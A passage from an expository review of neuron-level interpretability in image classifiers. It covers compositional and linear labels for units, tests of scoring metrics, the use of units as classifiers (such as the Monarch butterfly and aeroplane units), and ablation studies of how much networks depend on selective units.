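| Formula | Top 0.5% | 0.08 | 15% | 18% |
| Formula | Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% |
| Formula | Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% |
| Formula | Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% |
| Formula | Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% |
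| Formula | Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% |

Single concepts account for 14% of the active area at the peak, and formulas for only one percentage point more. The average over the five ranges is 37%, but much of that increase comes from the two lowest ranges, whose labels are often lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that apply to almost every photograph. La Rosa and colleagues found that the program also gives such labels to untrained networks, and concluded that they are defaults it uses when activations follow no pattern. In a sample of 128 units, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second lowest had default labels. Ranges 3 to 5, where such labels hardly occur, average about 27%.

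The middle activation ranges do add information. Low activations often go with general content, such as buildings or sky, and higher ones with more specific objects. Weaker activity tends to appear around the object that activates the unit most strongly. One unit responded to streets throughout its range, in settings that became more specific as activation increased. Another was labelled as windmill, closet and amusement park in different ranges, so looking only at its top photographs would have made it seem much more selective than it is.

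La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels for all its activation ranges were related. By that standard, about 85% of the units they inspected were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using peak activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective and the figures only indicative. Even so, the gap suggests that studies of peak activations make units look more specialised than they are.

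A unit's weaker activations also seem to affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect. This can happen when strong activations are rare. If a unit outputs 10 for one image in 200 and 1 for half of the others, its weak activations add up to about ten times as much as its strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng add that the images that produce lower activations often look very different from those that produce the highest, and can't be reliably predicted from them.

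They propose to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …

Each c(x) measures how far a concept is present in image x, and each w is a weight. A hypothetical unit might have a weight of 4 for lamps, 1.5 for windows and 0.5 for curtains. Unlike a formula of ANDs and ORs, this description predicts a number for every image, including those that activate the unit weakly, so its errors can be informative. Oikarinen and Weng test descriptions by using them to predict activations on images that weren't used to find them, which is close to what an explanation of the unit's responses should be able to do.

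### Whether a better search would help

Low scores might also result from beam search, which discards most formulas early and can't return to them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents the first practical algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula. The algorithm calculates the lowest and highest IoU that any completion of each partial formula could reach, and drops a partial formula if its highest value is below another's lowest. With Broden's overlapping labels, this takes about an hour and a half per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search. The guarantee covers formulas up to a fixed length, usually three concepts, that use each concept only once and add one at a time.

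Beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. For these units, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Beam search was therefore not the main reason for the low scores. The remaining possible reasons are the choice of concepts, the form of the labels and the units themselves.

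Formulas with the same IoU can imply different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. That claim is untested because the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. The optimal method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can support it.

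The choice of concepts is harder to fix, because a unit that responds to something missing from the list, like the vertical rails, scores poorly however consistently it responds. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human outlines with masks that a model draws for whatever concepts the user specifies. Users can look at the first results and then add or remove concepts. As with the segmentation network of 2020, the quality of the labels depends on the model that draws the masks.

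### Testing the scores and the labels

Researchers have used many scores besides IoU to judge labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 of them in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, starting with a small example. Six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit for pets is active on the first three.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
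|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first column is the unit's precision, which was 84% for the lamp unit in the 2014 study. Precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal". The second column is recall, which doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU identifies the right label. Oikarinen's group swaps the names "precision" and "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.

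Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The first removes a random half of a concept's labels to imitate a label that is too specific. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, it had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. Only five scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision failed the second test completely, because adding labels cannot lower the share of active images that have the label.

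Most failures came from rare concepts. If a unit is active on one image in 1,000 and its label fits that image and one other, the label is still right about 99.9% of the images, but its IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. The scores that failed include AUC, a common measure of how well examples are ranked. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave people a two-choice test, which Oikarinen's group puts in roughly the same class. This makes sense because someone who mistook a pet unit for an animal unit would usually still pick the right photograph when one activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.

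Passing is a minimum requirement. It shows that IoU falls when a label gets worse, but not whether 4% or 9% is a good score. In a further comparison on units whose meaning is known, such as output units, correlation identified the correct labels better than IoU did (0.88 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1), probably because IoU only records whether each activation is above or below a threshold.

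Labels also depend on which images are in the collection. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by drawing 100 new collections at random from the original, allowing repeats, and running Network Dissection on each. On average, a unit received its most common label in 79.2% of runs for ResNet-50 and 91.3% for ViT-B/16, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, the average was only 27.8%, and covering 90% of the runs took about seven different labels per unit. Many labels in a catalogue of ConvNeXt's units made from a single collection would therefore change with a slightly different sample of the same images.

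Yan and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a measured IoU can be from its true value. For a single concept, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. When the program chooses among many concepts, δ must be divided by their number. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.04 requires n to be about 3,400. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer images may do in practice, but a rare object may appear in far fewer than that.

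They also offer a way to build a short list of candidate labels that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and fits the unit clearly better than any other. A unit for vertical rails fails the first condition if rails are not among the candidates, and a polysemantic unit may have no single right concept.

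## Hits, misses and false alarms when a unit is used as a classifier

One way to check a unit's label is to use the unit as a classifier. The tester chooses a threshold, treats every photograph that activates the unit more strongly than this as a picture of the object, and compares the results with the correct labels. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Activation above the threshold | Activation below the threshold |
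|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows the object | Hit | Miss |
| Photograph does not show it | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Precision and recall follow from these counts, as does a third score, specificity:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

specificity = correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

A high threshold tends to give good precision but poor recall, and a low threshold tends to do the reverse. The 2014 lamp study used only the top sixty photographs, which amounts to a very high threshold, and reported only precision. Gale and colleagues set out to measure what that study left out, including recall.

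### Different scores for the same units

They ran AlexNet on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first hidden fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

For precision, they took the 60 photographs that activated a unit most and calculated the share that belonged to the most common ImageNet category. This approximates Zhou and colleagues' rule but gives lower scores to units with broad concepts. If a unit's top photographs showed six dogs from each of ten breeds, a paid worker would write "dogs" and the precision would be 100%, but the ImageNet count would give 10% because each breed is a separate category.

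A second score, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), came from Morcos and colleagues. It compares a unit's average activation for images in a category, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_other:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

The third, informedness, combines recall and specificity:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that performs at chance. For each unit, the researchers searched all categories and thresholds for the highest value.

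Units with a high CCMAS often had low precision. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 over its top 100 photographs. Another fc7 unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top photographs was orangutans, at 14%.

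CCMAS behaves this way because many photographs produce exactly zero activation in a unit, so μ_other can be tiny. If only one photograph activates a unit, that photograph's category gets a perfect CCMAS of 1, even though the unit doesn't respond to the rest of the category. CCMAS can also be low for a unit that separates a category perfectly from all others. In an artificial example, a unit responded strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to each image of one category than to any image outside it. Its precision was perfect, but its CCMAS was 0.06.

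No hidden unit came close to being a "grandmother cell". For each unit, the researchers measured the percentage of a category's images that activated it more strongly than any image from outside the category did. The highest result was 8%, for an fc7 unit that favoured Monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than the other 92% of the butterfly images did.

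Bowers, one of the group, had found such units in small networks. Those networks developed them when they had to remember several words at once, but not when they learned words one at a time. Gale and colleagues suggest that separate units keep the words from blending together, a problem AlexNet doesn't have because it identifies one image at a time. They acknowledge that the difference in size between the networks might explain the contrast instead.

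### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6 is the clearest example of the disagreement. Its precision is 0.98 and its CCMAS is 0.92, so it easily qualifies as a butterfly detector under the 2014 rule. But only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch butterflies that AlexNet classified correctly are among the unit's top 60 photographs. Recall at that threshold is therefore 5%, and 72 butterflies don't activate the unit at all.

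A lower threshold finds far more butterflies. At the best one, informedness is 0.82, which means that recall is at least 82%. It can't exceed 94%, because no threshold can capture the 72 butterflies with an activation of zero. The two thresholds give these counts, with ranges where the published figures do not fix an exact number:

| | Top 60 photographs | Threshold with the best informedness |
|---|---|---|
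| Hits | 59 | about 1,020 to 1,169 |
| Misses | 1,182 | 72 to about 220 |
| False alarms | 1 | up to about 88,000 |

Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above the second threshold are not of Monarch butterflies. They conclude that calling the unit a butterfly detector is a mistake.

The paper's figure of more than 99% can't be right. If recall is at most 94% and informedness is 0.82, at most about 12% of the other photographs can exceed the threshold. This gives the 88,000 in the table and means that non-butterflies make up no more than 98.7% of the photographs above the threshold. The same problem affects unit 3290, which also prefers Monarch butterflies and has the highest informedness of any unit, 0.91. Even with perfect recall, at most 9% of the other 720,295 photographs could exceed its threshold. That would be about 65,000 false alarms and 1,241 hits, so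 false alarms would make up at most about 98.1% of the total, but the paper again gives more than 99%.

Gale and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" in two senses, which could seriously mislead a reader. In their methods, it is the share of images outside the category that exceed the threshold, or 1 − specificity. In their results, it is the share of images above the threshold that are outside the category, or 1 − precision. For unit 3290, the rate is at most 9% in the first sense and about 98% in the second. Both figures can be true of the same unit because other images outnumber butterfly images by 580 to 1.

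These counts also don't record what is in the false-alarm images. In a collection with 1,000 equally common categories, six of them kinds of butterfly, a unit that responded to all butterflies and nothing else would have a precision of only 17% as a Monarch detector, though every false alarm would be a butterfly. Its informedness would be 0.995, which wouldn't reveal that "Monarch" was too narrow a label. This is a general weakness of informedness, which is a rescaled version of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. In the test that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for labels that are too specific, balanced accuracy calculated with the unit as the classifier fell for only 64% of real units, far too few to pass.

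### Synthetic images and bus units

Gale's group also asked people to judge synthetic images, made with a generator network to keep them realistic. For each unit, five or six people viewed a panel of 100 images and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour or texture did not count. At least 80% of the raters said yes for 4.3% of conv5 units, 3.1% of fc6 units and 59.3% of output units.

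The output units are a useful control because each has a category by design. About 40% of them failed, so a unit can fail even if it has a preferred object. The low figures for the hidden layers are therefore probably underestimates, although the gap between 4% and 59% is too large to dismiss. Even when people agreed that a conv5 panel showed an object, their answer matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time, compared with 95% for output units. Everyone thought one conv5 unit's images looked like dogs, and its top photograph was of a retriever, but the category with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

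To test other networks, the researchers took units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". There were 7 in VGG-16 and 17 in GoogLeNet, both trained on Places, and 25 in GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus categories. No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 photographs, and the unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had none. For 20 of the 49 units, none of the four example pictures on the Network Dissection website showed a bus.

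Average activations give more support to calling a unit an object detector. One of the two VGG-16 units that tied for the highest IoU had an average activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else, and 53 of its top 100 photographs were of buses. A random 100 photographs would include 0.3 of buses on average, so buses were about 180 times more common in the unit's top 100. The unit is plainly sensitive to buses, but it would fail the 75% rule of 2014. Some of its false alarms may be correct responses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, a response to the bus counts as an error.

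### Unit 150 and the rarity of aeroplanes

Bau and colleagues also used a unit as a classifier, and came to a more favourable conclusion. Their aeroplane unit, unit 150, had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. ImageNet has two aeroplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane", and they classified a photograph as an aeroplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4.

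In Gale's terms, this is an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71. Unit 150, the aeroplane detector, therefore scores lower than the two butterfly units (0.82 and 0.91), which Gale's group refuses to call detectors. The comparison isn't quite fair to unit 150, because the butterfly units come from layers nearer the output of a network trained on butterfly labels. Gale's group also picked the best of thousands of units and tested them only on photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. Even so, the disagreement between the two groups doesn't arise from one of them having found better units.

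They differ mainly in how common they take the object to be. Bau's group does not give recall and specificity separately, but suppose both are 0.856. The calculation can then use equal numbers of aeroplanes and other photographs, or two aeroplanes per thousand photographs, which is roughly ImageNet's proportion:

| Aeroplanes | Other photographs | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
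| 1,000 | 1,000 | 856 | 144 | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 499,000 | 856 | about 71,900 | 1.2% |

Both rows use the same unit and threshold. Balanced accuracy is 85.6% in both because it gives the two groups equal weight, however many photographs each contains. Precision falls by a factor of more than 70 between the rows.

The effect is easier to see with odds. A photograph that exceeds a threshold becomes more likely to show the object by a fixed factor:

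odds afterwards = odds beforehand × recall / (1 − specificity)

For unit 150, on the same assumption, the factor is 0.856 / 0.144, or about 6. Odds of 1 to 499 become about 1 to 84, a probability of about 1.2%. The unit therefore provides real evidence that the photograph shows an aeroplane, but far too little to conclude that it does. Which figure someone reports will depend on whether they care about the strength of the evidence (the factor of 6) or the reliability of the verdict (the 1.2%).

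### What "detector" should mean

The two groups' numbers are compatible, so part of the dispute is about the word "detector". Bau's group uses it for a unit that matches an object in Network Dissection, and supports the aeroplane label by showing that the unit responds much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other things. Gale's group thinks the word implies reliable classification, and that readers would expect much higher recall than 8%, the best it found at perfect precision.

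The group's more lenient standard requires only that hits outnumber both misses and false alarms at some threshold. The butterfly unit in fc6 fails at both thresholds in the table above. With the top 60 photographs, it has twenty times as many misses as hits. At the threshold with the best informedness, it has far more false alarms than hits. It might pass at a threshold in between. Measuring recall at 50% precision would show whether it does, but the paper measures recall only at 95% and 100% precision.

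Whether a unit meets this standard also depends on the image collection. With equal numbers of photographs of aeroplanes and of other things, unit 150 meets it easily at its published threshold, with 856 hits, 144 misses and 144 false alarms. At the same threshold, it fails when the photographs are in ImageNet's proportions. A unit is therefore a detector in this sense only for a particular set of images, so anyone claiming that a network does or does not contain object detectors needs to specify how common the objects are.

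### Parts, groups and locations

Defenders of single units can reply that Gale's tests measured the wrong thing. A unit may respond very reliably to a wing pattern, a wheel or a texture, none of which is an ImageNet category. It would then look like a poor butterfly detector even though it detects something else well. Gale and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the fc6 unit responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarch butterflies than in other categories. The reply is hard to refute unless someone specifies the feature, so testing it requires labelled parts.

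Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested individual units as detectors of object parts. They used photographs in which people had outlined 105 kinds of part, such as a horse's leg or a bicycle's wheel, and counted a response as correct only if it was in the right place. Their network was an AlexNet further trained to detect objects. They made the task considerably easier by looking only inside boxes already drawn around the right kind of object and by training a program to turn each unit's response into a box of the right shape.

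The researchers scored units by average precision, which averages a detector's precision over the whole range of recall. Some single units did well, with 58% for people's heads and 57% for bicycle wheels. But across all 105 parts, the best conv5 unit for each part averaged 19%. Selected groups of units averaged 24%, and for 34 parts a group exceeded 30%, the researchers' own "rather generous" threshold. For 71 parts, a group found more than half of the instances, but often with many false alarms. Using object labels instead of part labels therefore explains some of the poor results, but most remain. Some units may respond to textures or to parts that nobody outlined, which could explain more of the poor results.

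Another reply is that the detector may be a group of units. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik criticised the reliance on top images in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), six years before Gale's group did. They scored AlexNet's conv5 units on 20 kinds of object and found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. They then trained simple classifiers on growing sets of units. A classifier needed 15 units for people, 20 for cats, 100 for cows and at least 30 for most kinds of object to reach 90% of the performance of all 256 units.

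Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single units with weighted combinations of units for more than a thousand concepts. On average, combinations did better at recognising that a concept was present and at marking where it was. For most types of concept, recognition stopped improving once around 50 conv5 units were combined.

Units that are poor detectors on their own can be very useful together, as the odds calculation shows. Suppose four units each multiply the odds of an aeroplane by 6, as unit 150 does, and that their errors are independent. If all four exceed their thresholds, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,300, from 499 to 1 against to roughly 5 to 2 in favour. Real units' errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a network can still recognise aeroplanes well even if none of its units could do so alone. Unit 150 can therefore be useful, but Gale's main point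 still holds because the units detect aeroplanes as a group.

Finally, whole-image labels ignore location. Agrawal and colleagues measured how much location matters by reducing each conv5 feature map to its highest value, which keeps the strength of the response but discards its position. Average precision fell only from 65.6% to 62.5% for classifying images, but from 47.6% to 25.4% for drawing boxes around objects. Gale's tests on whole photographs therefore give little evidence of how well a conv5 unit would help to locate a bus. This limitation does not apply to the butterfly units, because they are in fully connected layers, which have no map of positions.

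Most of these measurements come from AlexNet, and the evidence from newer networks is indirect. Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine networks and found the newer ones no easier to interpret, but they did not count hits and false alarms across a whole collection. They also assumed that each feature belongs to a single unit, and they note that their results don't rule out other arrangements. It is still largely unknown whether units in recent networks would make better detectors by Gale's measures.

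## Removing units and measuring the damage

Ablation tests whether a network uses the information a unit carries. Researchers switch the unit off and run the same photographs through the network again. The other weights stay the same, so any change in the network's answers comes from removing the unit.

### What ablation can miss

Suppose a network labels a photograph "ski resort" whenever

2a + 2b + 0c > 1

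where a, b and c are the activations of three units, each of which outputs 1 for photographs with snow and 0 for all others. All three are perfect snow detectors, and counting hits and false alarms could not tell them apart. If a researcher removes a and b together, the network never answers "ski resort" again. Removing c changes nothing, because its weight is zero. But removing a alone changes nothing either, because b is enough to exceed the threshold. Someone who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses none of them.

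*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that this kind of redundancy can make ablation misleading, and recent networks seem to have a lot of it. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that pruning 90% of the channels (another name for convolutional units) in ConvNeXt-Base lowered its accuracy on small photographs in 100 categories only from 88.23% to 87.50%. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how much a channel reveals about the correct label from how easily other channels could replace it. In a pilot study on a smaller ConvNeXt, pruning methods based on replaceability beat those based on relevance to the label in all three training runs.

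Some researchers retrain the network after removing part of it. This tests whether the network can learn to work without that part, not whether it was using it before. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided the weights of two ResNets into ten bands by size, removed one band at a time and retrained. On a ten-category task, the networks recovered from losing any band except the one with the largest weights. Without that band, their accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of chance. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow range around the top 0.1% of weights. These weights are individual connections, so the result doesn't show which units matter.

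Removing a unit also requires choosing a value to replace its output, and most studies use zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which is about language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish the loss of the information that the unit carried ("deletion") from the damage that the replacement value does by misleading later layers ("spoofing"). For example, if a unit normally outputs 5 without snow and 8 with it, later layers have never received a zero from it and may respond erratically.

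A unit's activation can also be replaced with its average or with its value for a randomly chosen image. Li and Janson propose the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest, on average, to the original outputs. They prove that no replacement that is independent of the input image can do less damage, so any extra damage from another such method must come from spoofing. For the median component of a small language model, using the best constant did only 11% as much damage as using zero.

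Setting units to zero is probably less of a problem in the image networks discussed here, because a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing activations with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero in a convolutional network for small photographs. This is possibly because a rarely active unit has an average slightly above zero. Using that average for a lamp unit would add a faint lamp signal to every photograph.

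### Damage to overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues mainly asked why some networks do well on new images while others memorise their training examples. They trained networks on partly scrambled labels, which can only be memorised, and then removed more and more units in random order. Accuracy fell faster in these networks than in those trained on correct labels. Networks that do well on new images therefore seemed to depend less on individual units, which raised the question of whether selective units matter at all.

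The researchers used a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity with the formula that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS, then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network. Removing highly selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units with information about several classes.

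The correlation of −0.428 suggests that selective units matter less than others, but part of it may come from pooling the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, and removing units from early layers did more damage, so pooling would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship. The result for later layers is more relevant to object-selective units, because they are most common in those layers.

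Morcos and colleagues used these results to warn about methods built around selective units, but acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. The difference matters for a unit like the lamp unit of 2014, which could respond only to lamps and still have low selectivity for any one scene, because lamps appear in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies.

### Damage to particular classes

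Bolei Zhou, who had also led the 2014 lamp study, replied with Sun and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but they also measured the change in accuracy for each class. They tested AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, and removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

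One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so these two classes contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points, half the total loss. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, which on its own lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points.

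For more than half the units in this layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure takes the worst of 365 classes for each unit, and each class has only 200 test photographs. Suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome for 20 of the 200, and that each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. A typical class would then gain or lose about 2 points, but the worst of 365 would lose 6 or 7 by chance. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be due to chance.

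To control for chance, Zhou's group also removed random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the units in the layer, and again recorded the loss for the worst-hit class. These losses were smaller than those from removing single units. Chance affects both measurements equally, so individual units seem to be specialised. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

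Removing a more class-selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-hit class. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, from only how well the unit matched each labelled concept in Network Dissection. The program learned from three copies of the network and was right for 38.67% of the units in two other copies. A random guess among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. This is good evidence that what a unit responds to is related to what the network uses it for, although most of the predictions were wrong.

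Zhou and colleagues argue that their results are compatible with those of Morcos's group. This is convincing for ImageNet, because a 50-point loss in one of 1,000 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the same loss in one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 5 points unless other classes improved.

How much a class depends on single units also varies with the training method. Dropout switches off random units during training. When Zhou's group applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a unit did far less damage to individual classes, and fewer units matched a labelled concept. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is standard in many later networks, had a similar but weaker effect.

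### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues investigated how few units a network needs to recognise one kind of scene. They worked with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16. For each scene, they set every unit to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much worse the network became at telling that scene from all others. The score is a balanced accuracy, so chance is 50%. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect of removing groups of them on different photographs, which prevents lucky rankings from inflating the result. For ski resorts they found:

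| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Share of the advantage over chance that remains | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 100% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | 45% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 11% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 88% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Removing each scene's 20 most important units lowered the average score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Network Dissection labelled the top four units for ski resorts as snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau's group concluded that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler problems, such as detecting these objects.

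The removals alone don't show that a unit's label is connected to its importance, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The percentages would be the same if none of the 20 units responded to anything with a name. The researchers do offer some evidence of a connection. Units that ranked among the four most important for many scenes matched labelled concepts better than units that were important to one scene or none.

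A more direct test is to choose units by their labels and then remove them. Bau's group did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees 53.3% and left the buildings intact. For classifiers, the closest equivalent is the 2018 test that used a unit's matches with labelled concepts to predict which class its removal would harm most.

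The 20 units also help the network recognise other scenes. Removing them lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes by 0.7 percentage points. Failing on every ski resort would have lowered it by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points, so more than half of the loss came from other scenes. This is unsurprising, because the units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes.

The 77.7% in the last row may also overstate how capable the 20 units are, because balanced accuracy does not account for how rare ski resorts are, as with aeroplanes for unit 150. A network could reach that score by accepting 77.7% of ski resort photographs and 22.3% of all others. If each scene had the same number of photographs, this network would wrongly accept about 81 photographs for every ski resort photograph in the collection.

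The experiment's most important limitation for object detection is that it measures only how well the network classifies scenes. It shows that the label "ski resort" depends on a unit that responds to snow, but it doesn't test whether the network can still locate snow without that unit. It also doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the unit's response.

### Training networks to be less selective

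Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. It therefore can't show whether a network needs selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained 20 networks for each setting. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, gave these averages:

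| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than with ordinary training | about 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by two points, and even a threefold reduction did not lower it. Accuracy fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network the researchers tried.

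A network might satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest class selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, this maximum fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two, the maximum stayed about the same, so some of the selectivity may have moved.

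These results show that networks can classify images well without highly class-selective units, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the selective units it has. A network with low class selectivity could still contain units that detect wheels or fur, which are common to many classes.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training images, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last of the network's four modules. Discouraging selectivity from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, but discouraging it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The researchers suggest that the selective units in early and middle layers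 are mostly left over from a stage when they were useful.

They also removed units cumulatively, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones, as the 2018 results would suggest. In the last module it did more damage, throughout training. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers, but they had removed units one at a time. Redundancy could explain the difference, because removing one of several similar units may have no effect until the others are gone too. Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units made selectivity seem unimportant, but removing many made it seem beneficial.

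### Removing groups of similar units

More recent studies often remove whole groups of units with similar preferences, which reduces the problem of redundancy. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this with an AlexNet trained without labels to tell each ImageNet photograph from all the others. They identified units that responded more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using pictures that neuroscientists use to find regions with these preferences in the human brain. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's final features, set the units in one group to zero in every layer, and measured the change in accuracy for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five guesses.

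Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten worst-hit categories by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten by 2.4 points. The researchers had chosen the ten using separate photographs, so selection doesn't explain the size of the loss. When they removed random groups of the same size, no category was affected much more than the others.

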